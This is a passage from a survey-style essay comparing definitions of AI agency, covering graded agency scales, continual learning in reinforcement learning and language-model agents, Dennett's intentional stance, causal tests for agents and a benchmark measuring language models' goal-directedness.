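The example is harder to score if the software runs a booking website, because none of the three environments fits. A live website isn't a simulation, installing a correction there moves no tangible object, and no person has to act on the model's output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a financial system that could execute trades worth millions without a person, which also fits none of the three. They place Claude 3.5 "primarily" in a mediated environment while noting that it can also act more directly by calling other programs. A fourth row for digital environments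 would help, since so many language-model agents work there.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that efficacy rises sharply when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users. Two identical copies of a system could then have different scores because one has more customers. This makes sense for a regulator who wants to know how much harm a system could do, but it is odd if the score is supposed to measure how much of an agent the system is. The profile describes a system together with its deployment, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that it changes as the deployment does. They recommend regular reappraisal, but leave open when such a change produces a different agent.

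### Bent's minimum requirements and five dimensions

Bent combines a yes-or-no test with a scale. To count as an agent at all, a system must meet three requirements:

1. It has an active and measurable impact on its environment, through actions that alter it meaningfully and persistently.
2. It behaves in a goal-directed way, with multi-step planning and goals that adapt to the environment.
3. It has state awareness, meaning that it maintains and updates some representation of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

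Simple chatbots and image classifiers fail the initial test for agency. A system that passes can receive a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of five dimensions. Environmental interaction ranges from a factory arm that picks up parts at known locations to a household robot that combines kitchen tools to cook. Goal-directed behaviour ranges from adapting how the system pursues one main goal to forming abstract goals. Temporal coherence covers memory and consistency over time, and autonomy covers operating without guidance, especially when something goes wrong.

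Bent's example of the threshold level of learning and adaptation is a document classifier that its operators periodically retrain on checked data. An intermediate system learns while in use, and an advanced one also transfers what it has learned to new situations. She distinguishes learning from autonomy by when the benefit arrives, so a system shows autonomy if it recovers from an error immediately and learning if it does better next time because of the error.

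In her examples, a system's level can vary widely from one dimension to another. A language-model assistant that manages a calendar, books travel and remembers its user's preferences gets intermediate levels on four dimensions but only the threshold level on learning. The vacuum cleaner gets intermediate levels on temporal coherence and autonomy, and is weakest on learning. It still counts as an agent, although a machine that cannot improve with experience doesn't seem to reach the lowest level of learning.

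Bent calls the property she grades "agenticness". She avoids "agency" because in philosophy and sociology the word has long implied acting with intention, in ways that carry social or moral meaning. She thinks a description of software need not take a position on that. Shavit and colleagues likewise separate agenticness from consciousness, moral status and self-motivation. Someone can therefore use the scale while denying that agency itself comes in degrees. However, Bent doesn't keep entirely to this modest meaning. When she discusses borderline systems, she contrasts pattern recognition with "true agenticness", and requires goal-directed behaviour "beyond simple pattern matching". Measuring her five dimensions would not show whether a language model does anything beyond pattern matching.

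### Whether the scores can be compared or added

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't total their scores. The levels are only ranks, and nothing establishes that the step from A.3 to A.4 is as large as the step from G.2 to G.3. With equal weights, AlphaGo would get 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7, ChatGPT-3.5 10, Claude 3.5 13 and Waymo 14. If generality counted double, Claude and Waymo would tie at 16, and if it counted triple, Claude would lead by 19 to 18.

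It is safer to call one system more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, Claude 3.5 ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs can't be ranked. Waymo, for example, has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality. Chai and Railton draw the same conclusion and advise against ranking agents on a single scale.

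Adding up their own seven dimensions would be especially unsuitable because the total would count some of the same abilities more than once. They define expectation as a combination of representation and goal-directedness, and autonomy as the ability to exercise the other six capacities without outside control.

Some authors use overall ratings anyway. The review *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications* rates robots as high, moderate or low on autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, adaptability and decision-making, under the heading "overall agenticness". One multi-robot system is rated high on adaptability because it reassigns a task when a robot cannot do it. Another system, which calls in a person or a second robot when it gets stuck, is rated low. The difference may be defensible, but it depends on whether the reviewers count asking for help as adapting.

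### Who sets the levels

Most of these scales depend on judgements of this kind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call for industry, safety researchers and governance bodies to refine theirs together, and Bent describes her ratings as purely illustrative. More reviewers might produce more consistent scores, but the reviewers would first have to agree on what they were rating.

*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, a proposal for classifying how agents govern themselves, separates what a system's design makes possible, what its operators permit and what it actually does. An agent able to rewrite its own configuration might be permitted to do only routine tasks, and might do only those. The proposal ranks agents by what their design makes possible, because permissions and monitoring may fail to restrain a capable system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* instead treats autonomy as a design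 decision, separate from capability. It defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels mix the two approaches. A.5 describes what a system can do without oversight, while A.2 includes a duty for the principal to stay engaged. Suppose the heating loop has the release tool but must wait for a developer's approval before each use. A reviewer might rate it A.4 based on capability or A.3 based on permission. The difference would matter if a law attached duties to one of those levels.

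### Whether a threshold returns

Bent's minimum requirements bring back the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent. This is consistent with agency coming in degrees, because a property can vary by degree and still have a minimum, as when surveyors decide how high a hill must be to count as a mountain. But her requirements are themselves matters of degree. Someone has to decide how persistent a change must be, or how many steps make a plan, and Bent leaves measurable standards to future research.

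Bent's second requirement, that an agent's goals should adapt to the environment "rather than having fixed optimization targets", causes particular trouble. Zhang and colleagues' maze learner, one of the two systems she opens her argument with, has such a target because the game's rewards are fixed. Read literally, the requirement could exclude much of reinforcement learning, where "agent" has been the standard word for decades. Bent's threshold example allows a more generous reading, since it is a warehouse program that keeps its main goal and changes only its approach. Bent also seems to apply the minimum inconsistently. She says that static expert systems, which apply rules written by people, fall below it partly because they cannot learn, but learning isn't one of the three requirements and the vacuum cleaner meets the minimum without it.

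Other graded accounts have thresholds too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that something is not an agent if it has no goal or cannot influence its environment, so GC.0 and E.0 mark a boundary. (Their description of E.0 nevertheless refers to "an AI agent" that can only observe.) *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopts Chan and colleagues' four properties and requires a system to show a combination of them "to some significant degree". A catalogue must either include or exclude each product, so its compilers have to decide what degree is significant. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), still describes definitions of AI agents as "nebulous".

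*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, separates agency from autonomy more clearly. It calls a system agentic if the system pursues an explicit goal by acting, evaluating what it observes and adapting its next action. Using tools or making several model calls in sequence is not enough. The review grades autonomy by how much control people keep. This resembles the loop view with a scale added for supervision. A graded account can therefore describe the systems in Ng's gray zone in more detail, but anyone who uses the noun "agent" still has to choose a cut-off.

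### How the five systems score

The one-shot model has a profile much like ChatGPT-3.5's on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Its efficacy is E.2 because a developer applies its answer to the project. Bent would not count it as an agent, since it turns one input into one output and keeps no record of the project.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel refer to agents that "merely execute predefined workflows", so the fixed workflow qualifies as an agent with low autonomy, probably A.1. Its generality is also low, because it uses a versatile model for a single job. Its efficacy can still be higher than the tool loop's if it installs corrections automatically while the loop has to wait for approval. The workflow probably doesn't meet Bent's requirements. It changes the project, but the workflow's developer did the planning, and it carries nothing over from one report to the next.

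The tool loop reaches about A.3 and GC.3, and its efficacy depends on its tools. Bent considers language models with tools an edge case, and whether this loop passes depends on what "between interactions" means. The context preserves the project's state from one tool call to the next, so the loop passes if each call is an interaction but fails if an interaction is a whole session.

The notes file removes that doubt, so the tool loop with memory is an agent under either reading. It also scores higher than the plain loop on temporal coherence. Its level for learning is less clear, because Bent gives only the threshold level to the assistant that remembers preferences but an intermediate level to the language-model characters of Smallville, a simulated town, which mainly store and retrieve memories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would record the notes under goal complexity, because memory lets a system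 pursue goals that take more than one session.

The weight-updating agent reaches at least the intermediate level for learning on Bent's scale, since it learns while in use. But it has no notes file, and weights that make successful repairs more likely don't obviously represent the project's current state. If Bent's third requirement applies across sessions, this agent could fail it despite learning the most of the systems compared. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the agent starts with the same profile as the plain tool loop, and learning affects its scores only by changing what it can do. If months of date repairs leave it unable to fix web pages, its generality could fall.

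## The view that continued learning is central to agency

The loop view leaves out learning, and Bent's scale includes it as only one of five dimensions. Some researchers, especially in reinforcement learning, give it a much larger role. *Agentic Web* (2025), a survey of agents that use the internet, states that "true agency requires the ability to learn from experience".

People who write about this often run three claims together:

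- An agent's behaviour must respond to its inputs.
- In some environments, the best agents never stop learning.
- A system that has stopped learning is not an agent.

A thermostat responds to its inputs without learning anything. A chess program that has stopped learning may still be an agent, even if it would lose to one that kept learning. Most language-model products would not count as agents if agency required continued learning, because developers freeze the models' weights before release, but they could still count if learning only made agents better.

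Almost everyone accepts that agents respond to inputs. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines an agent by its policy, which gives a probability for each possible next action based on what the system has observed and done so far. The claim that the best agents never stop learning comes from work at Google DeepMind, described below. That claim is about how agents rank and does not define what an agent is.

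Few authors say outright that a system must learn to be an agent. Besides *Agentic Web*, the clearest case is *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025), which says that "an immutable system is not agentic". The remark comes from a discussion of identity over time, in which an agent must stay recognisably the same yet be able to change. "Immutable" is also a stronger term than "no longer learning". A tool loop with frozen weights still changes in one sense, because its context grows with each call.

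If a system must keep learning to be an agent, then some famous systems, awkwardly, don't qualify. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, point out that AlphaGo learned Go in training and then played with a fixed policy. On this view, AlphaGo was an agent during training but not when it beat the champion Lee Sedol. They also mention a checkers engine that has provably solved the game. It could never be an agent, because it has nothing left to learn. One could consistently reply that the learner was the agent and the fixed program is only its product, but then the program that chose the moves against Lee Sedol was still not an agent.

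### Sutton on language models

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, is a prominent critic of systems that stop learning. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that language models have no goals, and that a system without goals is just "a behaving system". He also argued that they don't learn from what happens to them. In his view, they predict what a person would say rather than what the world will do in response, so unexpected events can't lead them to change.

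Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem will often notice that its approach is failing and try another. The leap-year repair is similar, since the model changed its rule when the test for 1900 failed. But Sutton means a change to the agent's weights. When Patel asked how an agent would retain everything it learns in a new job, Sutton answered that in a continual learner the information "just goes into the weights".

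He was blunter in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The host suggested that current assistants do learn, because they store memories about their users and adapt in context. "Their weights never change," Sutton replied. Javed, his former student, added that new context changes a model's state but teaches the model nothing. (The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do keep learning, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis.)

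The main argument for this view is the "big world hypothesis". The world is far more complex than any agent in it, so an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. For example, a new employee becomes useful by learning one company's habits and one client's tastes, which nobody could have taught in advance. This is a good reason to expect the best agents to keep learning, but it doesn't show that a system must keep learning to be an agent, and Sutton's complaint is mostly about intelligence. In his standard model, an agent has a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component and a model of how the world responds to actions. Learning is how an agent acquires these four parts and keeps them accurate, so the model doesn't count it as a separate part.

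In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a more positive case for continued learning. They complain that language-model systems work in short episodes, in which an agent answers a user's question after perhaps a few tool calls and carries little or nothing over to the next question. They want agents to have a single stream of experience lasting years. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and revise its advice. Their leading example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence for learning from experience, but it doesn't establish that agents must keep learning indefinitely.

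Silver and Sutton also call the short-episode systems "agents", so they don't reserve the word for lifelong learners. Their idea of learning is broad, since they write in a footnote that an agent may adapt "by any means", including by updating weights or by adapting in context based on feedback. By that standard, the tool loop learned something when it corrected its leap-year rule, though Sutton's remark about weights seems to imply that it didn't.

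### A formal definition of never ceasing to learn

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to make "never stops learning" precise. They start with a set A of at least two actions and a set of possible observations. A history is the full record of what the agent has done and observed, in order, and H is the set of all possible histories. An agent is any function

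λ: H → Δ(A),

which takes a history and returns a probability for each action. A program that never learns is therefore an agent, and so is one that ignores its observations and tosses a coin. Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. Their definition doesn't even require an agent to respond to its inputs.

Because of this generality, an agent's function alone does not distinguish learning from following a very complicated rule. A program that improves at chess over a million games is also a single fixed function from histories to moves, one that returns better moves when the history contains more games. The solution is to compare the agent with a set of simpler agents, called a basis and written Λ_B.

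Any non-empty set of agents can serve as a basis. For a neural network, each base agent might be the network with one particular setting of its weights. A learning rule σ then selects a base agent for every history. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, is such a rule because it replaces one setting of the weights with another in response to experience. The basis *generates* an agent λ if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour exactly, so that

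λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

for every history h that could actually occur. Here σ(h) is the base agent selected after h, and σ(h)(h) is what that base agent does next. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. One can therefore describe every agent as if it were searching through simpler ones.

What matters next is whether the search ends. An agent *reaches* the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like one particular base agent forever. Two definitions follow:

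- **Definition 4.1.** An agent is a continual learning agent, in a given environment and relative to a given basis, if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis.
- **Definition 4.2.** A problem consists of an environment, a measure of performance such as average reward, a set of available agents, and a basis within that set that generates it. It is a continual reinforcement learning problem if none of the best-performing agents ever reaches the basis.

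The conditions are strict, since a single possible history that leads an agent to settle down disqualifies it. But a program whose behaviour kept changing by ever smaller amounts would count as a continual learner, though Abel and colleagues mention a variant that would treat a close enough match as settling. They also prove that no general procedure can determine whether an agent reaches a given basis. The loop view is much easier to apply because one can usually check it by reading the code.

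Whether the fixed workflow counts as a continual learning agent depends on the basis. Its last step, considered alone, is a choice between submitting the correction and forwarding the report. Suppose the basis contains two base agents, one that always submits and one that always forwards. The workflow switches between them according to the test results, and it never settles on either as long as both results remain possible. It is therefore a continual learning agent relative to this basis, even though its code never changes. If the workflow itself is added to the basis, it matches a base agent from the start and is no longer a continual learning agent, although it behaves exactly as before.

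Abel and colleagues show that problems have the same feature. Apart from a special case, every continual learning problem stops being one under some other basis. They give two replies to the objection that this makes the definition empty. First, they conjecture that any definition involving "learning" and "convergence" must rest on some arbitrary reference object. (*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar argument about agency itself.) Their second and more important reply is that the choice is rarely arbitrary in practice. Designers pick a network size their resources allow and a training method that works, and these determine the basis and the learning rule.

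The practical reply works well for an ordinary neural network. It also answers the workflow example, since nobody designed that program as a search between always submitting and always forwarding. It helps less with a language model in a harness, where designers can adjust both the weights and the notes file. They could take the possible settings of the weights as the basis, or hold the weights fixed and treat each version of the notes file as a separate base agent. Both choices are sensible, but they lead to different conclusions about the tool loop with memory.

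Other researchers have nevertheless used the definition in *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) to show that an agent can be a continual learner under assumptions close to ergodicity. Ergodicity roughly means that long-run averages don't depend on where the agent started.

### An experiment with ten switching environments

Abel and colleagues illustrated the definition with a small experiment. The learner moves around a grid that has ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. The version changes with probability 0.001 at every step, so each lasts 1,000 steps on average. The learner sees its position but not which version it is in. Each version has a different best policy, so the policy that is best now will no longer be the best after the next switch.

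Both learners in the comparison used Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q of how much reward each move will eventually bring. After a move, it adjusts the estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (target − old Q).

The target combines the reward just received with the estimated value of the new position, and α is the step size. Both learners usually took the move with the highest estimate, but chose at random 15% of the time. One kept α at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero, as is standard when the aim is to settle on a solution. The learner with the constant step size earned more reward on average over 250 runs.

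For example, suppose a learner's estimate is 10 when a wall appears, and every later target is 0. With a step size α of 0.1, the estimate drops below 1 after 22 updates. If α has already shrunk to 0.001, the estimate is still about 9.8 after 22 updates, so the learner keeps walking into the wall.

Abel and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because they designed the environment so that it had to be a mistake to stop learning. The experiment therefore clarifies the definition but doesn't show how common such environments are. A program that had memorised all ten versions of the environment, and only had to work out which one it was in, would probably have beaten both learners. It would switch policies forever and so would count as a continual learner relative to the same basis, although in the ordinary sense it would have nothing left to learn. A language model with frozen weights may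 be doing something similar when it reads a new project and adopts its conventions.

### Learning as adaptation

A year later, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argued in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the whole field should change its emphasis, and objected to three of its habits.

The first is that researchers concentrate on environments and neglect agents. The field has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. It has no equivalent for agents, since Q-learning, for example, describes only one way an agent might work. This suggests that Abel did not regard the 2023 definition, which treats agents as functions from histories to actions, as a definitive account of agency.

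Researchers also treat learning as a search that can stop once it finds a solution. That suits backgammon, where a program can play until it has mastered the game. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan prefer to treat learning as adaptation, with agents that keep improving and may never find an optimal policy. They admit that this leaves open how to measure progress when there is no solution to compare with.

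Finally, they question the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Later work showed that the hypothesis holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires any two outcomes to be comparable, which rules out the view that happiness and justice have no common measure. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want researchers to consider other ways of describing goals, though they don't reject the hypothesis.

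In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) reply that "adaptation" explains little without a definition. They base theirs on evolution, which they say combines two processes. The first improves a solution to a known problem. The second keeps producing variety with no objective beyond survival, which is why many different ways of flying have evolved. On this account, the weight-updating agent carries out only the first, since all its learning serves a fixed reward for passing tests. Hamidi and Deacon don't think evolution is enough to explain agency either, and they look for the foundations of agency in thermodynamic theories of the origin of life.

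### The case for learning after release

Behdin and colleagues apply the 2023 definition to commercial systems. Companies usually train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has dropped too far. They argue that this is a mistake in "measurable deployment", their term for settings where a system is too limited to find the best policy but still receives a reward signal after release. For example, a ride-hailing company can see which rides were completed, and a coding assistant can record which suggestions programmers accept.

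They give four reasons why a frozen policy goes out of date in such settings. The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. Outside conditions change too, people revise the goals, and situations come up that no training could have covered.

One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor collects responses to the current model, trains on them and releases a new version, with each cycle taking one and a half to two hours. This led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The benefit was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, gained more than $30 million a year in revenue from a system that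 kept learning how to match drivers with riders. These gains are substantial, but the examples don't show how much of the gain came from learning continually rather than from learning from real use at all.

Behdin and colleagues distinguish continual learning problems from continual learning algorithms. A problem may require endless learning even though every available algorithm would forget too much while attempting it. The best possible agent for such a problem never stops learning, but a company might still be right to freeze the agent it has.

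Behdin and colleagues partly accept the objection that regular retraining is already a form of continual learning. They count retraining as a learning rule, but say that people outside the system usually decide when and how to retrain, whereas a true continual learner decides for itself. This makes Cursor Tab hard to classify. It learns all day if the company's release process is part of the agent, but is otherwise a rapid succession of frozen models.

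Another objection is that a frozen policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly before release. Lyft's team conceded that a self-updating algorithm is hard to trust. Behdin and colleagues answer that a frozen policy is also risky, because it degrades as the world changes and someone then has to notice the decline.

### How "continual learning" changed its meaning

While reinforcement learning researchers were defining endless learning, the authors of surveys were widening the term. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey from August 2026, begin with the classical definition. A model faces a sequence of tasks, each with its own data. While it trains on task k, it has little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. The aim is to keep the total expected loss on all tasks so far,

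E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[L_k],

as low as possible. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on date faults and 0.9 on web pages. Training on web pages lowers the second figure to 0.3, but forgetting raises the first to 0.8. The total was 1.1 and is still 1.1, so the training has achieved nothing overall. This is the trade-off between plasticity and stability. Classical methods try to improve it by mixing in old examples, protecting important weights, or giving each task its own part of the network. The definition concerns a model and its data, and it has no place for actions or an environment.

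Actions and environments arrived with the roadmap by Zheng and colleagues, published in January 2025. Their tasks are things like buying a laptop on a shopping website, with a goal, a starting page and a reward. The objective is to find a policy π that maximises

J(T₁, π) + J(T₂, π) + … + J(T_n, π),

where J is the expected total reward on a task. This is quite different from never stopping. If one fixed policy could do every task well, it would meet the objective and could stop learning, whereas in the DeepMind definition a problem is continual only if no base agent is among the best. The roadmap's prose is more demanding than its formula, and describes agents that adapt throughout their lives. But it also says that existing language-model agents are typically static, so it does apply the word to systems that don't learn.

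The roadmap also locates learning in four kinds of memory, whereas the classical definition covered only the model's weights. Working memory is roughly the context, episodic memory records past events, semantic memory is an external store of knowledge, and parametric memory is the weights.

More recent work often refers to "self-evolving agents", which change their harness, their weights or both in response to experience. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 218 papers on memory and presents memory as the means by which agents evolve. The agent selects what to keep during a task and later condenses these records into facts and reusable skills. The survey even includes an update in the basic agent loop, in which an agent interprets its instructions, acts, observes the outcome and updates "its internal state or memory". Updating either one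 is enough, and a growing context is arguably an internal state, so every tool loop would meet this description.

Hou and colleagues explain the shift by naming three assumptions behind the classical work: that a system learns in a training stage before release, that it stores what it learns in its weights, and that it learns by gradient descent on data supplied from outside. They turn these assumptions into questions about when, where and how a system learns. The agent with the notes file learns after release, in the harness, and without gradients. The weight-updating agent also learns after release, but in its weights, by gradient descent on the results of its own actions.

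Their scheme counts a process as learning only if the system stores something that can influence its later behaviour. A model that samples twenty answers and picks the best may do better on that question, but this doesn't count because the system is the same afterwards. This test of persistence is clear and easy to apply.

It does not specify who does the writing, however. Hou and colleagues' examples include the rule files that programmers edit by hand to tell a coding assistant how to behave. If that is continual learning, the programmers do much of the learning. Hou and colleagues do ask whether hand-tuned engineering counts as a learning mechanism, and by the standard of Behdin and colleagues, it would not.

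Many products count as continual learners only under the wider definition. Sutton can therefore say that an assistant with frozen weights and a file of notes never learns, while a survey can list the same assistant as a continual learner. Whether notes can substitute for weight updates is a separate question that only experiments can answer.

### What this means for the five systems

All five systems respond to their inputs and are agents in the broad sense used by Abel and colleagues. Whether they learn depends on how learning is defined.

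| System | Adapts to feedback during a task | Keeps what it learned for later tasks | Changes its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot model | No | No | No |
| Fixed workflow | No | No | No |
| Tool loop | Yes | No | No |
| Tool loop with memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weight-updating agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a system must learn to be an agent, the one-shot model and the fixed workflow are not agents on any of these readings. The plain tool loop counts as an agent if adapting in context is enough, as it is in Silver and Sutton's footnote, but not if the learning must persist, because it carries nothing over from one session to the next. The notes file persists between sessions, so the tool loop with memory would be an agent by the standard of Hou and colleagues. If learning means changing the weights, as Sutton insists in his interviews, only the weight-updating agent qualifies.

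The formal definition of a continual learning agent gives similar results once the basis is fixed. If each base agent is the model with one setting of its weights, free to use everything in its context, then the tool loop with memory matches a single base agent from the start and is not a continual learner. The tool loop does count as a continual learner if each base agent is instead the model with one fixed version of the notes, because every useful new note switches it to a different base agent. This holds for as long as the notes keep changing what it does. The weight-updating agent is a continual learner under the basis of weight settings, but only if its training never settles. If its developers let the step size shrink to zero, it becomes an ordinary tool loop with fixed weights.

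## The view that agency is goal-directed behaviour

Sutton's other complaint about language models was that they have no goals. To judge that, one has to know what having a goal involves. Hardly anyone thinks a rock rolling downhill is trying to reach the valley, but opinions differ about whether a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20°C. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and his co-authors credit the philosopher Daniel Dennett with the puzzle of what principle could decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency.

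*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out its behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The physics of a chess computer is too complicated to predict its moves from, but one can still predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

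For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really has beliefs and desires. The lectern in his lecture room doesn't qualify. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but everyone already knew it would stay put, so the story adds no predictive power. The same goes for the rock. The thermostat qualifies, though only as a "degenerate" case, and Dennett imagines improving it with eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, under which talk of goals must unite behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal's search for food would pass, since it takes many forms with no common chemical cause. A simple thermostat would fail, because one temperature-sensitive switch accounts for everything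 it does.

### A causal definition

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn this idea into an experimental test. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as it would if that were its goal, but it would do nothing differently in a wider pipe.

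They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

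The causal diagram has two levels:

choice → position → cheese

ice (p) → rule for choosing ← placement of the cheese (q)

The upper line describes a single run, in which the mouse's choice affects where it ends up and therefore whether it eats. The lower line describes what shapes the mouse's rule over many runs. An arrow from p to the rule means that the mouse chooses differently once it has had a chance to learn about different ice.

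| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

In the first row, a clockwork mouse that always goes right would do as well as a real mouse. The difference shows only when p or q changes, so observing a system in one setting is not enough to identify an agent.

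The method can also separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter starts handing out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse is. The mouse no longer has any reason to adjust to the ice, so it must have cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under the strict assumptions that agents always make the best available choice and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism in a way the agents can learn about. When two agents share a goal, such as a robot and the person it is helping, the procedure wrongly merges them into one.

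### Where a model with frozen weights adapts

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so by the causal definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent and the frozen policy it produces generally isn't. On this reading, all of a language model's adaptation happened during training.

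Language models differ from most frozen policies, however, because people can tell them things. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's four levels of adaptation: evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They think language models probably belong on the highest level, because they learn from people in training and can learn more from a prompt.

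Suppose a developer changes the editing tool in the tool loop so that it counts lines from zero instead of one. The model's next edit lands one line too low. The model rereads the file, notices the mistake and subtracts one from every line number in its later edits. The developer's change altered how the model's actions influence the world, and the model adapted without any change to its weights.

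Whether its *policy* has adapted depends on what "policy" means. If the policy is the complete function from contexts to outputs, it is the same as before, and only the context is new. If it is the rule by which the loop edits files for the rest of the session, it changed after the first mistake. The second reading seems fairer. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would usually adapt if suitably informed, and they note that people are easy to inform in ordinary language. It would be odd to disqualify a model that adapts when given the same information in the same way. The model can use abilities acquired in training to adapt to changes it observes or reads about in context, but it won't adapt to a change that leaves no trace there, at least until someone retrains it.

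### Measuring goal-directedness apart from ability

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it, or may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it by

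GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀]).

E[R] is the system's average score on a task, E[R₀] is the average score from random actions, and E[R*] is the best average score possible for a system with the same relevant abilities. A GD of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two models each have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random choices give an average height of 15 cm. Model A measures well enough to reach 17 cm but averages only 16.5 cm, so its GD is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Model B measures badly and could reach only 16.2 cm, but it does average that height, so its GD is 1.2 / 1.2 = 1. Model B is more goal-directed even though Model A builds taller towers.

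E[R*] is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a model would do if it tried its hardest. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing each required skill alone. For the tower task, they record the errors a model makes when asked only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulate 10,000 towers built by a builder that makes errors of that size but always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

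They ran four tasks with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

- *Information gathering* is the tower task. Each measurement of a block has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of its height.
- *Cognitive effort* asks for the blocks to be divided into two towers of nearly equal height. The model knows the heights and only has to state its answer.
- *Plan and execute* makes the model build those towers. One action in five goes wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the work.
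- The *combined* task is the same, except that the model must first measure the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Taking fewer measurements makes the estimates less accurate, since a single measurement of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, while the average of 25 is off by about 0.2 cm. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

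The goal-directedness scores differed from plain performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but no better than the other models when it also had to plan one, so its goal-directedness score was low. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property. In a further test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

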